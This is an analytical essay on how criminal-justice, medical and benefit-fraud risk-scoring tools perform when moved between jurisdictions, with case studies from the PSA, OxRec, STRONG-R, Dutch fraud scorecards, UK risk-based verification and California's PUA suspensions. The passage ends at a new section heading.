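The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that American courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. It converts nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, a New Mexico study by the Institute for Social Research, reports that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed the tool from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The aim was a single formula that would work anywhere in the country. Every court that adopts the PSA uses the same scoring but decides for itself what to recommend at each score.

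McLean County, Illinois, which has about 170,000 people, adopted the PSA in January 2016. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, tested it on four years of local cases. The county had made 7,796 assessments. In 6,345 of them the defendant spent at least one day free before the case ended, and the results cover only those:

| Outcome | All released defendants | Lowest score, or no flag | Highest score, or flag | AUC |
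|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 15.5% | 4% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Missed court | 18.1% | 9.1% | 51.8% | 0.70 |
| New arrest for violence | 5.5% | 4% | 13% | 0.61 |

So the scores rank people by risk in McLean County. By a common rule of thumb, the first two AUCs are moderate and the third is weak. The rates imply that the tool flagged about one in six released defendants for violence, and somewhat over a third of those whom police later arrested for it. About seven in eight flagged people were not later arrested for violence.

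One extra point on the missed-court scale went with an increase of 3 to 13 percentage points in the rate of missed court, depending on the step, so a judge who treats every step as equal would misread some of them. One of the score's inputs, whether a defendant had missed court in the past two years, correlated more strongly with missing it again than the total score did. This suggests that the national weights don't suit this county especially well.

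Greiner and colleagues compare the PSA with chance, not with its performance in the original 300 jurisdictions. Their study therefore shows that the PSA ranks people better than chance in McLean County, but not how much accuracy it lost in the move.

Their rearrest figures may also be too low, because they had records only from the county's own departments, which might not show arrests elsewhere in Illinois. They asked the state police for statewide data in May 2020 and still had no approval in October.

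The AUCs for new arrests and missed court were higher for White defendants than for Black defendants. At the same new-arrest score, the two groups had similar arrest rates, but at the two lowest missed-court scores, Black defendants missed court 5 to 7 points more often. These results by race are harder to use because the study's counts don't agree. Its summary table lists 3,036 Black and 3,324 White released defendants, together more than the 6,345 in the study, while the text gives 2,662 and 3,309 and puts nearly 6% of cases in neither group. Someone would need to resolve this before a court relied on the comparison.

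### The violence flag in Cook County

Cook County, which includes Chicago, adopted the same tool in 2015. A news investigation, The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, compared the county's figures for October 2017 to December 2018 with the development data and with results from two states. With McLean County added, the violence figures look like this:

| Place | Flagged people later arrested or charged for violence | Comparison group |
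|---|---|---|
| Development data | 7% | |
| Cook County | About 1% | 0.5% of unflagged people |
| Kentucky | 3% | 1% of all defendants |
| McLean County | 13% | 4% of unflagged people |
| New Jersey | 14% (highest risk category) | |

The formula is the same in all these places, but the hit rate varies more than tenfold. Relying on the 7% would have led an official in Cook County to greatly overestimate the danger from flagged defendants and an official in McLean County to underestimate it.

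Part of the variation probably comes from how each place defines violence. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Model Bond Court Dashboard* for the end of 2020 uses a narrow category of murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Prosecutors had charged 0.9% of 62,732 released felony defendants with one of these. Adding other offences against people, such as ordinary assault and battery, raises the share to 3.1%.

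The Appeal's percentages seem to use the narrow category. The dashboard shows that 4.9% of released defendants had the flag, but it doesn't divide new charges by flag. As a rough estimate, if flagged defendants were also twice as likely as everyone else to face a new charge under the wider definition, their rate would be about 6%, close to the 7% in the development data. Most of the apparent steep drop in Cook County could then be due to the difference in definitions.

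That wouldn't fully account for the flag's weaker performance. A flag that only doubles the rate separates people less well than one that triples it, as in McLean County. The ratio should also depend less on the definition than the rate does.

The top score for new crime shows a similar gap. In the development data, police rearrested 55% of released people with that score. In Cook County, prosecutors charged 24% with a new offence, and in McLean County, police rearrested 30%. The difference between charges and arrests probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since McLean County also counts arrests.

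Arnold Ventures told The Appeal that the PSA's "focus and functionality remain consistent" everywhere and that courts can allow for local factors when they set release conditions. A court can do this only if it knows its local rates. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, said that many jurisdictions don't collect the data they would need, and suggested regular recalibration. According to Kentucky's training materials, flagged people were 17 times as likely to commit violence. The state's court system called this a mistake when The Appeal asked.

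The Cook County figures are also old. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), an advocacy group, says the PSA is still used there, but under rules that allow a detention hearing only if prosecutors file a petition. The group of people released under these rules is likely to be different, so the 2018 rates may not apply to them.

### Outcomes that detention hides

All these rates leave out the people whom judges kept in jail, because someone in jail can't miss court and has little chance of a new arrest. Greiner and colleagues point out that this can make an accurate risk score look inaccurate. Suppose the score correctly identifies a risky group, and judges then use other information to detain the most dangerous people in it. The people they release are safer than the group as a whole, so the arrest rate at that score understates the group's risk.

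The effect could be large. According to The Appeal, more than half of Cook County's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. Suppose judges released exactly half of those with the top new-crime score, and 24% of the released half faced a new charge. That is 12% of the whole group. If judges had released the other half too, anywhere from none to all of them might have faced a charge, so the rate for the whole group could be anything from 12% to 62%. The 55% from the development data falls inside that range. (It, too, counts only released people, and nobody can assume that the original courts released the same kinds of people.)

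Greiner and colleagues know of no established statistical technique that solves this problem, which is smaller where judges release nearly everyone. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, compared with 84% in Cook County and 69% in Kentucky, and a spokesman for New Jersey's courts suggested that release rates partly explain the different results. New Jersey's 14% is therefore probably the best guide to what high-risk people do when released, at least in that state. Benefit agencies have the same problem with recipients whose cases nobody reviewed.

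### One reoffending model in four countries

Detention is less of a problem for a tool that predicts what people do after leaving prison. The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, or OxRec, uses 14 facts about a person's background, criminal history and mental health to estimate the risk of violent reoffending within one or two years of release. A team led by Seena Fazel, a psychiatrist at Oxford, built it using Swedish national registers. Fazel and colleagues have since tested it in England, the Netherlands and Tajikistan, so these tests are not independent of its developers.

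Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, followed 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area. OxRec ranked their risk almost as well as it had in Sweden, with a one-year AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.74. But they reoffended at two to three times the predicted rate. Observed rates were 31% after one year and 43% after two, about 20 percentage points above the predictions. This implies average predictions of roughly 11% and 23%, close to the Swedish rates of 12% and 21%.

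The main reason may be that the two studies recorded different outcomes. The Swedish data counted only convictions, while the English study also counted people whom police suspected of a violent offence. Beaudry and colleagues note that official reoffending statistics are similar in the two countries, and they think the original calibration would have been better if the definitions had matched. They also used police warnings in place of medical diagnoses, and because they had no data on education, income or severe mental disorder, they gave everyone the Swedish average for each.

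After recalibration, a cut-off of 40% risk over two years flagged 77% of the people who went on to reoffend, with a hit rate of 56% and a false-positive rate of 46%. The predicted and actual totals now matched because recalibration adjusts the model to make them match. The researchers used the same 1,770 people to recalibrate and test the model, so the study doesn't show how well the corrected model would predict reoffending among the next year's releases. Even on this sample, it slightly overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.

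In the Netherlands, the unadjusted model instead predicted too many new violent convictions. Among 9,072 people released from prison, 16% had one within two years, which was below the Swedish rate. The model's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.76 in a Swedish test of the same outcome.

The move to Tajikistan was the most extreme. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, followed 970 people for a year. The predictions were too low at every level of risk, even though the base rates were similar (15% in Tajikistan and 12% in Sweden). One likely reason is that only 8% of the Tajik group had a previous conviction for violence, compared with 53% of the Swedish group. This would have lowered the Tajik group's predicted risk, although they reoffended slightly more often than the Swedish group.

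Two numbers do most of the work in the correction. OxRec calculates

$$\text{risk}=1-S^{\exp(c\,L)}$$

where *L* is the weighted sum of a person's risk factors, *S* is the share of people with *L* = 0 who don't reoffend, and *c* stretches or compresses the differences between people. The Swedish version has *S* = 0.7992 and *c* = 1, and the Tajik version has *S* = 0.4708 and *c* = 0.8093. For someone with *L* = −1, the predicted risk rises from 8% to 28%. People stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

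In Tajikistan, the researchers also had to estimate new weights for length of imprisonment, which related to reoffending differently there. They suggest that a mass amnesty in October 2019 caused the difference, because most prisoners left before the end of their sentences. This is conditional shift with a traceable cause, which an official could have known about before running the model. The new weights raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.70.

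A larger English test should help to separate the causes. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people released between 2008 and 2021 that defines violence in line with the Swedish original. If the predictions are still far too low, the difference in definitions can't have been the main problem.

### From Washington State to Tennessee

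Prison and probation services often buy a risk tool "off the shelf" and use it with its original weights. Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues (2024), in *Never Going to Let You Down*, measured what Tennessee would have lost by doing this. Washington State developed the tool, STRONG-R, using data on 56,606 people under supervision. It has separate models for men and women and for four kinds of new felony conviction (violent, property, drug and any). Tennessee needed a tool within six months because of a new law, which left no time to collect outcomes first.

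The developers started with a stopgap. They found 16 items that both states recorded, used them to match Washington cases to Tennessee ones, and fitted new weights to the matched Washington cases. Tennessee used this version from 2017. Once the state had two-year outcomes for 14,092 men and 3,597 women, the developers fitted the weights again to local data. They also ran the original Washington models on the same people, to see what would have happened without any adjustment. The AUCs were:

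| | Washington model in Washington | Washington model in Tennessee | Matched version in Tennessee | Local version in Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, average of four outcomes | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Women, average of four outcomes | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Women, drug felonies | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

This comparison is unusually useful because it keeps the people and outcomes the same and changes only the weights. Matching, which corrects for a different mix of cases, recovered 2 of the 7 points that men's models lost and 4 of the 9 that women's models lost. Using local outcomes recovered nearly all of the loss. That fits the census experiments, where conditional shift caused most of the large losses. The comparison isn't proof, because 16 items may miss important differences between the states, and the developers also improved the coding of some answers in the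 local version.

The worst result was an AUC of 0.58 for women's drug felonies, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. An agency that checked only the average, or only the model for men, would have missed it.

Hamilton and colleagues helped to build STRONG-R, the tool that performs well here, and they report no calibration figures. Calibration very likely needed attention, because 25% of the Washington sample had a new felony conviction, compared with 16% of the Tennessee sample. Hamilton and colleagues also mention that reoffending fell 15% after Tennessee adopted STRONG-R, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that fall the tool caused.

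Earlier studies tested two other widely used tools outside the places they were built. The Level of Service Inventory (LSI) had an AUC of 0.77 among the 112 residents of Canadian halfway houses used to develop it, 0.69 elsewhere in Canada and 0.61 in the United States. The AUC of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS) was 0.70 among 678 people on probation in Ohio and 0.59 in Indiana. In Texas, where officials adapted the questions to the local population, its AUC was 0.66.

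Hamilton and colleagues attribute these falls to moving the tools. Some of the loss is probably due to overfitting, which would have shown up even on new cases from the original location, especially for tools built on few cases. Overfitting is less of a concern in the STRONG-R comparison, because its developers tested each model on cases they had held back. Differences in record-keeping may also contribute. The LSI's Canadian evaluators could use a central criminal database, while American records are scattered and may miss some reoffending.

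The US Justice Department also funded a comparison of juvenile risk tools in ten jurisdictions, published in 2013 by the National Council on Crime and Delinquency. It mostly compared different tools in different places, so a weak result could reflect either the tool or the place. It therefore provides less evidence about moving a tool than the Tennessee figures do.

### Ranking accuracy and calibration after a move

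Several of these studies give an AUC for both ends of a move:

| Tool and move | AUC at source | AUC after the move | Unadjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec, Sweden to England (one year) | 0.74 | 0.71 | Too low |
| OxRec, Sweden to Tajikistan (one year) | 0.74 | 0.69 | Too low |
| OxRec, Sweden to the Netherlands (two years) | 0.76 | 0.68 | Too high |
| STRONG-R, Washington to Tennessee, men | 0.76 | 0.69 | Not reported |
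| STRONG-R, Washington to Tennessee, women | 0.73 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| ORAS, Ohio to Indiana | 0.70 | 0.59 | Not reported |
| ORAS, Ohio to Texas, with adapted questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | Not reported |
| LSI, original sample to other Canadian agencies | 0.77 | 0.69 | Not reported |
| LSI, original sample to US agencies | 0.77 | 0.61 | Not reported |

Ranking accuracy (AUC) fell by 3 to 16 points each time but stayed above chance. The smallest fall may not be real, because the margin of error for England runs from 0.69 to 0.74. Under pure label shift, where only the base rate changes, the AUC would have stayed the same, so a target agency that adjusts only for a new base rate is probably missing some other difference.

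There is much less evidence on calibration, and all of it comes from one tool, OxRec, in three countries. Its predictions were too low in two of them and too high in the third, so an agency couldn't have applied a standard correction without local outcomes. OxRec roughly kept its ranking accuracy when it moved, but not its calibration. Nobody has published calibration results for the other tools, and the fall from 0.70 to 0.59 shows that ranking can also get much worse after a move.

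The tools in follow-up studies aren't a random sample of those that move between agencies. Researchers study tools that agencies keep using and that have usable records, and some researchers have a stake in the result.

### A kidney model trained mostly on men

Hospitals have tested whether a model works for a group that was rare where the model was built. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that the model can give up to 48 hours' warning. Only 6.38% of the patients in the original data were women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, and the developers had already noticed that the model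 performed less well for them.

A team led by Jie Cao rebuilt key parts of DeepMind's model using decision trees, trained the rebuilt version on veterans' data and tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the patients are more evenly split between men and women. Cao (2024) gives the full account in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*. Because the team tested a reconstruction, the results are evidence about the method and the data more than about DeepMind's exact model.

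The model performed worse for women in both places. Its predicted risks for them were inaccurate for milder kidney injury, and it was worse at ranking them by risk for more severe injury. The problem already existed at the VA, but women were such a small share of the patients there that it barely affected the overall figures. At a hospital with many more women, the same weakness affects many more patients.

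Cao and colleagues then updated the model with Michigan data. This largely closed the gap between men and women at Michigan, but the gap remained among veterans. That suggests a shortage of women in the training data was not the whole explanation, since adding more women should then have helped in both places. Women who have served in the armed forces may differ from other women in ways that affect the model's predictions, or the VA may describe them differently in its records. Either way, an update that works at the target agency may not work if the source agency adopts it.

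Another kidney study shows how hard it can be to describe the difference between two hospitals. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* tested a model from one American health system at five others. All five had lower overall rates of kidney injury than the first, but three had higher rates of moderate to severe injury. A correction based on the overall rate would lower everyone's predicted risk, including that of the serious cases doctors most want to catch.

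### Child protection and consultation responses

Some well-known moves have been described but not measured. Eckerd, a non-profit organisation in Florida, developed Rapid Safety Feedback to pick out child-protection cases that needed urgent review. Eckerd reported that abuse deaths among children in its care in the Tampa area stopped after it introduced the programme. Illinois adopted a version and dropped it in 2017. The Chicago Tribune reported that the software had estimated at least a 90% chance of death or injury for each of more than 4,100 Illinois children, and that the head of the state's child-welfare agency said it wasn't predicting the bad cases.

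None of this shows how accurate the tool was in either state. The Florida claim covers the whole programme, including the extra reviews, and child deaths are rare enough that a few years without one could be luck. The director's complaint was about recall, but it was based on particular deaths rather than a count of all the children who were harmed. The ratings allow one check, since calibrated probabilities would mean that at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would have died or been injured unless someone intervened. Intervention makes any follow-up difficult, because a caseworker who acts on a correct warning may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it.

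Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI, uses a language model to sort free-text answers to public consultations. The model proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each answer to themes. In 2025, the Scottish Government became the first to use it on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Other public bodies have used it since.

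OxRec is used to answer the same question in every country, but Consult is given a new question and a new list of themes for each consultation. Its agreement with human readers on one consultation is therefore only indirect evidence about the next. The agreement rate also depends on how difficult the material is. If the tool matches an official's choice of themes for 75% of answers, it is doing badly where two officials working separately would agree on 90%, but well where they would agree on only 60%.

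The public evidence doesn't settle whether a good result on one consultation carries over to another. The savings in staff time that ministers have publicised are not evidence either way. A proper test would run the same version of the model on several consultations and have two people independently code a random sample of answers from each.

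## Fraud-scoring tools shared between benefit agencies

Benefit agencies have shared fraud-scoring tools for more than twenty years, but hardly anyone has measured a tool's accuracy both before and after a move. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, freedom-of-information requests and answers to parliaments. The reported cases show what agencies knew about a tool's accuracy when they adopted it, and what they could have found out for themselves. They can't be used to estimate how often transfers fail, because journalists rarely investigate a tool that a second agency adopts without trouble.

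An agency can lack a usable test result for several reasons. Nobody may have tested the tool anywhere. Someone may have tested it on another population or another benefit, in which case the agency needs a reason to believe that the result still applies. Or the agency may have enough cases to run its own test but never do so.

### The Dutch fraud scorecard

Dutch municipalities pay social assistance, the benefit of last resort. More than two decades ago, the national employment agency UWV began offering them the fraud scorecard (*fraudescorekaart*), a spreadsheet and a program that turned facts about a person into risk scores. Over a hundred municipalities used it, according to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the broadcaster VPRO and the newspaper NRC. *Fraudescorekaart meldpunt*, a report by the trade union FNV, counts 158 since 2004.

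The inputs included a person's occupation, education, debts and neighbourhood. Each of six kinds of fraud had its own score: unreported taxed work, partly reported work, untaxed work, hidden savings, a hidden partner and a false address. Driving a taxi counted as a risk. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, adds that hairdressers, builders, owners of small cleaning firms and people living on caravan sites also tended to score high.

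Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the calculation as a web tool, and 165 people sent FNV the scores it gave them. One person scored 54 for untaxed work, and another scored 5,610 for a hidden partner. The spreadsheet seems to have multiplied risk factors together. For unreported taxed work, people scored 138 and 207; 268 and 402; and 230, 344 and 517. Within each set, the scores rise by a factor of about 1.5, which would be unlikely if the spreadsheet added points.

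A tool that multiplies its factors is harder to move between agencies, because small errors compound. If five factors are each 20% too high for a new municipality, the score will be about 2.5 times what it should be. Overlapping factors compound too, so a builder with little education in a poor neighbourhood could get three penalties for what is largely one circumstance.

Lighthouse Reports found that nobody had externally validated the scorecard and that no scientific evidence supported its weights. Indicators such as "risk neighbourhood" depended on subjective interpretation. If each municipality drew up its own list of risky neighbourhoods, the same tick in the spreadsheet meant different things in different municipalities.

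The scorecard therefore had no guarantee even before it moved. Its users could have created one, since together they scored hundreds of thousands of people. A municipality could have given the same checks to a random sample of high and low scorers and compared the results. Instead, municipalities often gave high scorers extra checks, including unannounced home visits, and some treated low scorers very differently.

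Of the 160 people who answered FNV's question about extra checks, 90 believed their score had led to some. Several described checks that found nothing, including the person who scored 5,610. But the respondents had contacted a union hotline, so they weren't a random sample, and they could only guess at their municipality's reasons. Their accounts show how a wrong flag can harm someone, but not how many flags were wrong.

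### The same calculation inside DPS-Matrix

In 2007 four social services in the south-east of the Netherlands developed DPS-Matrix, software that contained the scorecard's calculation and sorted people by their risk of breaking the rules and their chance of finding work. *Binnenlands Bestuur*, a local dossier on the tool, quotes a government guide from 2011, when twenty more municipalities were about to pilot the software. A municipality could partly set the rules for predicting who would find work, to reflect local factors, and adjust them over time, but it could not change the rules for predicting fraud.

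The designers evidently saw that a prediction about jobs might not hold in another labour market. But they treated fraud as if it worked the same way everywhere, apparently without a test result to justify handling the two differently.

According to Labour councillors in Nieuwegein, a town near Utrecht, municipalities began altering the system's fixed rules themselves after 2012, and its designer objected. One software supplier dropped DPS-Matrix, partly because the original developers had not actively supported or developed it for years. By then, two municipalities could both have said they used DPS-Matrix while running different, untested formulas.

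UWV withdrew the scorecard nationally in 2020. Emails that Lighthouse Reports obtained show officials worried about how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The association of Dutch municipalities also advised its members to stop. Five municipalities near Utrecht kept using DPS-Matrix.

Four of the five share a benefits agency, Werk en Inkomen Lekstroom. In its policy plan for 2022, quoted in *Binnenlands Bestuur* (2022), the agency called the method well thought out and said it had proved useful. It seems to have relied on many years of use instead of a test. In January 2022, the agency had also told local councillors that it did not work with algorithms.

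All five municipalities stopped using the spreadsheet after journalists exposed it in June 2022. The four that share an agency replied that it had never been used to decide who got a benefit, only who went through the regular procedure and who got a shortened one. That is a fair point about how much harm a wrong score could do, but it doesn't explain why they expected the scores to be right. In 2023 the Dutch data protection authority gave all five municipalities two months to account for their use of the tool.

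### SyRI's results from one town

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system that combined records from several authorities to find possible benefit and tax fraud in selected areas. In *High-Risk Citizens*, Braun asked the ministry for results from Capelle aan den IJssel, Eindhoven, Haarlem and Rotterdam, which had all used SyRI or begun to. The ministry had results only for Capelle, where SyRI had produced 113 risk reports. Officials found no violation in 62 of those cases.

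That puts the hit rate at 45% at most. Nobody can tell whether this is good, because the ministry gave no figure for people in the same area whom the system did not flag. Officials had asked for SyRI in Capelle because they thought the area had unusual problems, so a town with less fraud would probably get a lower hit rate. The other towns had only Capelle's result and lacked the information needed to adjust it for their own areas. A Dutch court banned the system in February 2020 because it intruded too far on people's privacy and was too opaque.

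### Totta Data Lab in Nissewaard

In 2015 the Dutch government gave municipalities more responsibility for welfare and expected them to provide it more cheaply. Kersing describes in *The Digital Welfare State* how consultants, companies, municipal innovation departments and welfare associations promoted data-driven tools as a way to do this. One supplier, the Amsterdam company Totta Data Lab, predicted fraud among people on social assistance.

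Totta sold a method rather than one finished model. Its co-founder Jesse Luk explained the method to van Bruxvoort (2021) in *Towards the design of legally privacy-proof and ethically justified data-driven fraud risk*. The company wrote the program in whichever of two programming languages the local data scientist preferred, and used random forests (large collections of decision trees) or neural networks. Three users were public about using it: Nissewaard, a municipality near Rotterdam, and two regional agencies, Orionis and Lekstroom. Lekstroom is presumably the agency that kept DPS-Matrix. Amersfoort was developing its own version.

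Even basic descriptions of the product vary. De Ingenieur's *Algorithm predicts welfare fraud* calls it deep learning, which means large neural networks. Totta Data Lab's *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel bijstandsfraude* (2020), written for Nissewaard, reports that neural networks did no better there than picking people at random. A municipality that heard from another that the algorithm worked would have needed to find out which algorithm the other meant.

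For Nissewaard, Totta used the municipality's own records on current and former recipients, such as their household, past benefits and missed obligations. It trained on a random 75% of them and tested on the other 25%. In each test it looked at the ten people with the highest predicted risk and counted how many had a recorded irregularity:

| Version | Confirmed out of ten |
|---|---|
| Narrow definition of irregularity | 5 on average |
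| Wider definition, which adds investigations that saved money | 6 on average |
| Random forest | 8 |
| Rulefit, a method that gives reasons for each score | 7 |
| In use, across several municipalities | 2 to 5 |

Totta chose Rulefit because it was nearly as accurate as the random forest and gave staff some insight into each score. The last row comes from De Ingenieur and concerns earlier versions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, if a held-out test suggests seven or eight hits and investigators find two to five, the gap needs an explanation, and there are several possible reasons in how Totta ran its tests.

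Ten cases are so few that seven hits are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Totta also used the top-ten result to choose among techniques, which makes the chosen technique look better than it is. If four techniques each had a true hit rate of 50% and made independent errors, the best of them would average between six and seven hits. Totta's minimum for building a model was about 3,000 clients and 50 confirmed irregularities. With 50 irregularities, a 25% test set would contain only about a dozen of them.

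The rise from five hits to six under the wider definition of irregularity doesn't show much either. Totta counted it as an improvement, but random selection also finds more irregularities when more outcomes count as one. To show an improvement, the company would have had to compare each version with random selection under the same definition. Another municipality would also need to know which definition a quoted hit rate used, since Totta introduced the wider one specifically for Nissewaard.

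Timing may also have helped the model. For people with no recorded irregularity, Totta took a snapshot of the file at a random moment while they were on benefit. For people with a recorded irregularity, it took the snapshot 62 days before their investigation began. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from when the snapshots were taken. For example, if suspicious signals tend to build up in a file before staff open an investigation, the model could learn to recognise people who were about to be investigated. It would lose this advantage in use, when everyone's snapshot is taken on the current date.

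### What Nissewaard's checks covered

Nissewaard had an unusually good chance to run a stronger test. In Gemeente Nissewaard's *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*, the municipality's data protection officer explains that until about 2018 staff had to review the files of all 2,300 or so recipients every year, at three hours per file. With Totta, they investigated only the ten highest-scoring recipients each quarter, which cut the work from about 6,900 hours a year to 120.

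Before the last full round of checks, Nissewaard could have asked Totta to score everyone, withheld the scores from staff, and then compared them with what staff found. It would have learned the model's recall as well as its hit rate, at almost no extra cost. The officer's account mentions no such comparison, and it was no longer possible once staff checked only forty files a year.

Luk responded to worries about bias by saying that the model would learn from its mistakes. Totta fed back the results for people the model had wrongly flagged, and for people it had missed but someone later reported. This corrects some errors, but not those where the model misses someone and nobody reports them. Municipalities where residents rarely report their neighbours would therefore get fewer corrections.

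The municipality of Nissewaard had the system reviewed only after using the model for some time. Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg (2020) completed a privacy assessment, *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet*, in July. The Utrecht Data School, a university group, ran an ethics review, and Nissewaard was the first of more than thirty organisations to receive no recommendations for changes. In August the data protection officer concluded that the municipality met the requirements for using algorithms and could explain what happened with the data.

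Less than a year later, a study that Nissewaard commissioned from TNO, a Dutch research institute, took a much less favourable view of the algorithm. State Secretary Wiersma summarised the findings in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021), a set of answers to the Dutch parliament. TNO found it hard to check whether Totta met the requirements for using the algorithm, including those on transparency. It also found that the program gave different results for the same input. Nissewaard stopped using it in July 2021.

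Randomness is one likely explanation for the different results. A random forest makes random choices while it learns, so two runs on the same data give slightly different scores unless the programmer fixes those choices. With about 2,300 people and ten investigations a quarter, small differences could decide who was investigated. They also undermine the test result of seven out of ten, because it came from one run and the next might select other people.

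Totta had tested Nissewaard's model on the right population, so the case doesn't fit any of the usual reasons for having no test result. But the test was small, and the independent examination came years late. Municipalities can have the same problems with models built entirely for themselves, as Rotterdam and Amsterdam did, but a shared supplier can repeat them in every municipality it serves.

Information about the problem also spread poorly. Wiersma told parliament that he didn't know whether other municipalities used Totta, although van Bruxvoort had named two of them six months earlier. He was willing to tell municipalities about TNO's findings but said he had no power to make them stop. He also defended the general approach, because targeted checks spare many people from having to send in documents. That benefit depends on accurate targeting, which nobody had established for the other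 municipalities.

The lawyer Anton Ekker, who won the case against SyRI, wondered whether municipalities had enough expertise to do this well, given how much they depend on outside suppliers. NL Times quoted him in *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents*, its report on a survey by Dutch broadcasters. TNO has since helped write a national guideline on profiling algorithms, which the standards body NEN published in June 2026, according to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026).

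### Risk-based verification in UK councils

British councils have had more explicit instructions to watch their results. In 2011 DWP allowed them to vary the evidence they ask for when someone claims housing benefit, a practice called risk-based verification. Software puts each claim into a low-, medium- or high-risk group. Low-risk claimants have to provide less evidence, and high-risk claimants face the extra checks that Big Brother Watch described. Suppliers such as Xantura and TransUnion sold the software to many councils, and Big Brother Watch estimated in 2021 that such software had scored more than half a million applicants.

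DWP told councils in its guidance to record how much fraud and error they found in each risk group, and to expect more in the high-risk group. This amounts to a local test in every council, which the Dutch scorecard never had, but a risk score that works badly can still pass it.

Suppose 5% of claims contain an error in both the high-risk and the low-risk group, so the score is worthless. High-risk claims get full checks, which catch 80% of errors, and low-risk claims get light checks, which catch 20%. The council will record errors in 4% of high-risk claims and 1% of low-risk ones, and conclude that the score quadruples its chance of finding an error. To avoid this, it has to give a random sample of low-risk claims the full checks. Councils that did so have validated the score locally, while the other councils' results mostly reflect how thoroughly they checked each group.

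The guidance also told councils not to publish their risk categories, since applicants could use them to avoid checks. But withholding the categories makes it harder for one council to learn from another's results.

The claimant population has also changed. Most new working-age claimants now get help with rent through Universal Credit, so new housing benefit claims come mainly from pensioners and people in supported or temporary housing. If a supplier built its model on the old mix of claims and didn't refit it, a council that kept using the same tool would be relying on a validation result for a different population. The council's own records from before the change would also reflect the old mix.

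### California's frozen claims

The largest case involves Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a benefit that had existed for less than a year. The US government created it in March 2020 for self-employed people and others who couldn't get ordinary unemployment insurance. That same month, the information company Thomson Reuters bought Pondera Solutions, which sold fraud-detection software to benefit agencies in several states. California's Employment Development Department brought in the company while trying to stop a wave of fraud.

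Any tests Pondera ran before 2020 can't have covered PUA. They would have covered other benefits, such as ordinary unemployment insurance, where an agency can check a claim against an employer's records. Self-employed people often have no employer to confirm that they lost work. An honest PUA claim could therefore look like a suspicious claim for ordinary insurance, so a test result for ordinary insurance gives little assurance about PUA.

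Around 1 January 2021 the department reviewed nearly 10 million PUA claims and suspended 1.4 million of them (about 14%) as potentially fraudulent, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which advises the state legislature. The Insurance Journal (2021) gives a total of 3.5 million potentially fraudulent claims, which includes nearly 2 million that the department had already disqualified. The department said it would tell the people affected how to prove their identities.

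The state analyst's office criticised the EDD's decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts without warning. Hundreds of thousands of people had gone at least a month without a payment when ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* appeared. The rush to verify identities had caused further delays, and the EDD extended its deadline.

The analyst's 2022 report uses a smaller count than the 1.4 million claims from January 2021. CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022) quotes the report as saying that the department and an outside contractor identified 1.1 million claims. Advocates commonly cite the analyst's finding that about 600,000 of these, or 55%, were legitimate. That would be 43% of the January 2021 total, but the two totals may not cover the same claims. The figures also don't separate claims the contractor's software picked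 out from those the department found itself, so they don't measure the software's accuracy.

The other 500,000 claims weren't necessarily fraudulent, because some people may have missed the notice, lacked the right documents or given up. CalMatters (2023) found that the department separately cut off more than 3 million people who hadn't sent in documents it had asked for, while unopened mail piled up in its offices. If 600,000 claims were legitimate, the hit rate was at most 45%, and possibly much lower. Some of those 600,000 claims may have come from people who proved their identity but weren't entitled to the benefit.

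Capelle's hit rate was also at most 45%, but officials there looked at the data and investigated before they stopped or reclaimed any payments. California stopped payments before investigating, so the same proportion of wrong flags left hundreds of thousands of people without their income for weeks.

The department had a reason to act quickly, since fraudulent claims cost money every week. But it could have used an earlier case to check its suspicions. In September 2020, it had told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 debit cards for suspected fraud, also without a plan for restoring those that belonged to legitimate claimants. Checking a sample of those accounts would have given it an early idea of how often it was right. It could also have verified a random sample of 400 newly flagged claims before suspending the rest. If 55% of the flagged claims were legitimate, a sample of that size would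 normally have produced an estimate within five percentage points of that figure.

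## Benefit-fraud systems that failed within one agency

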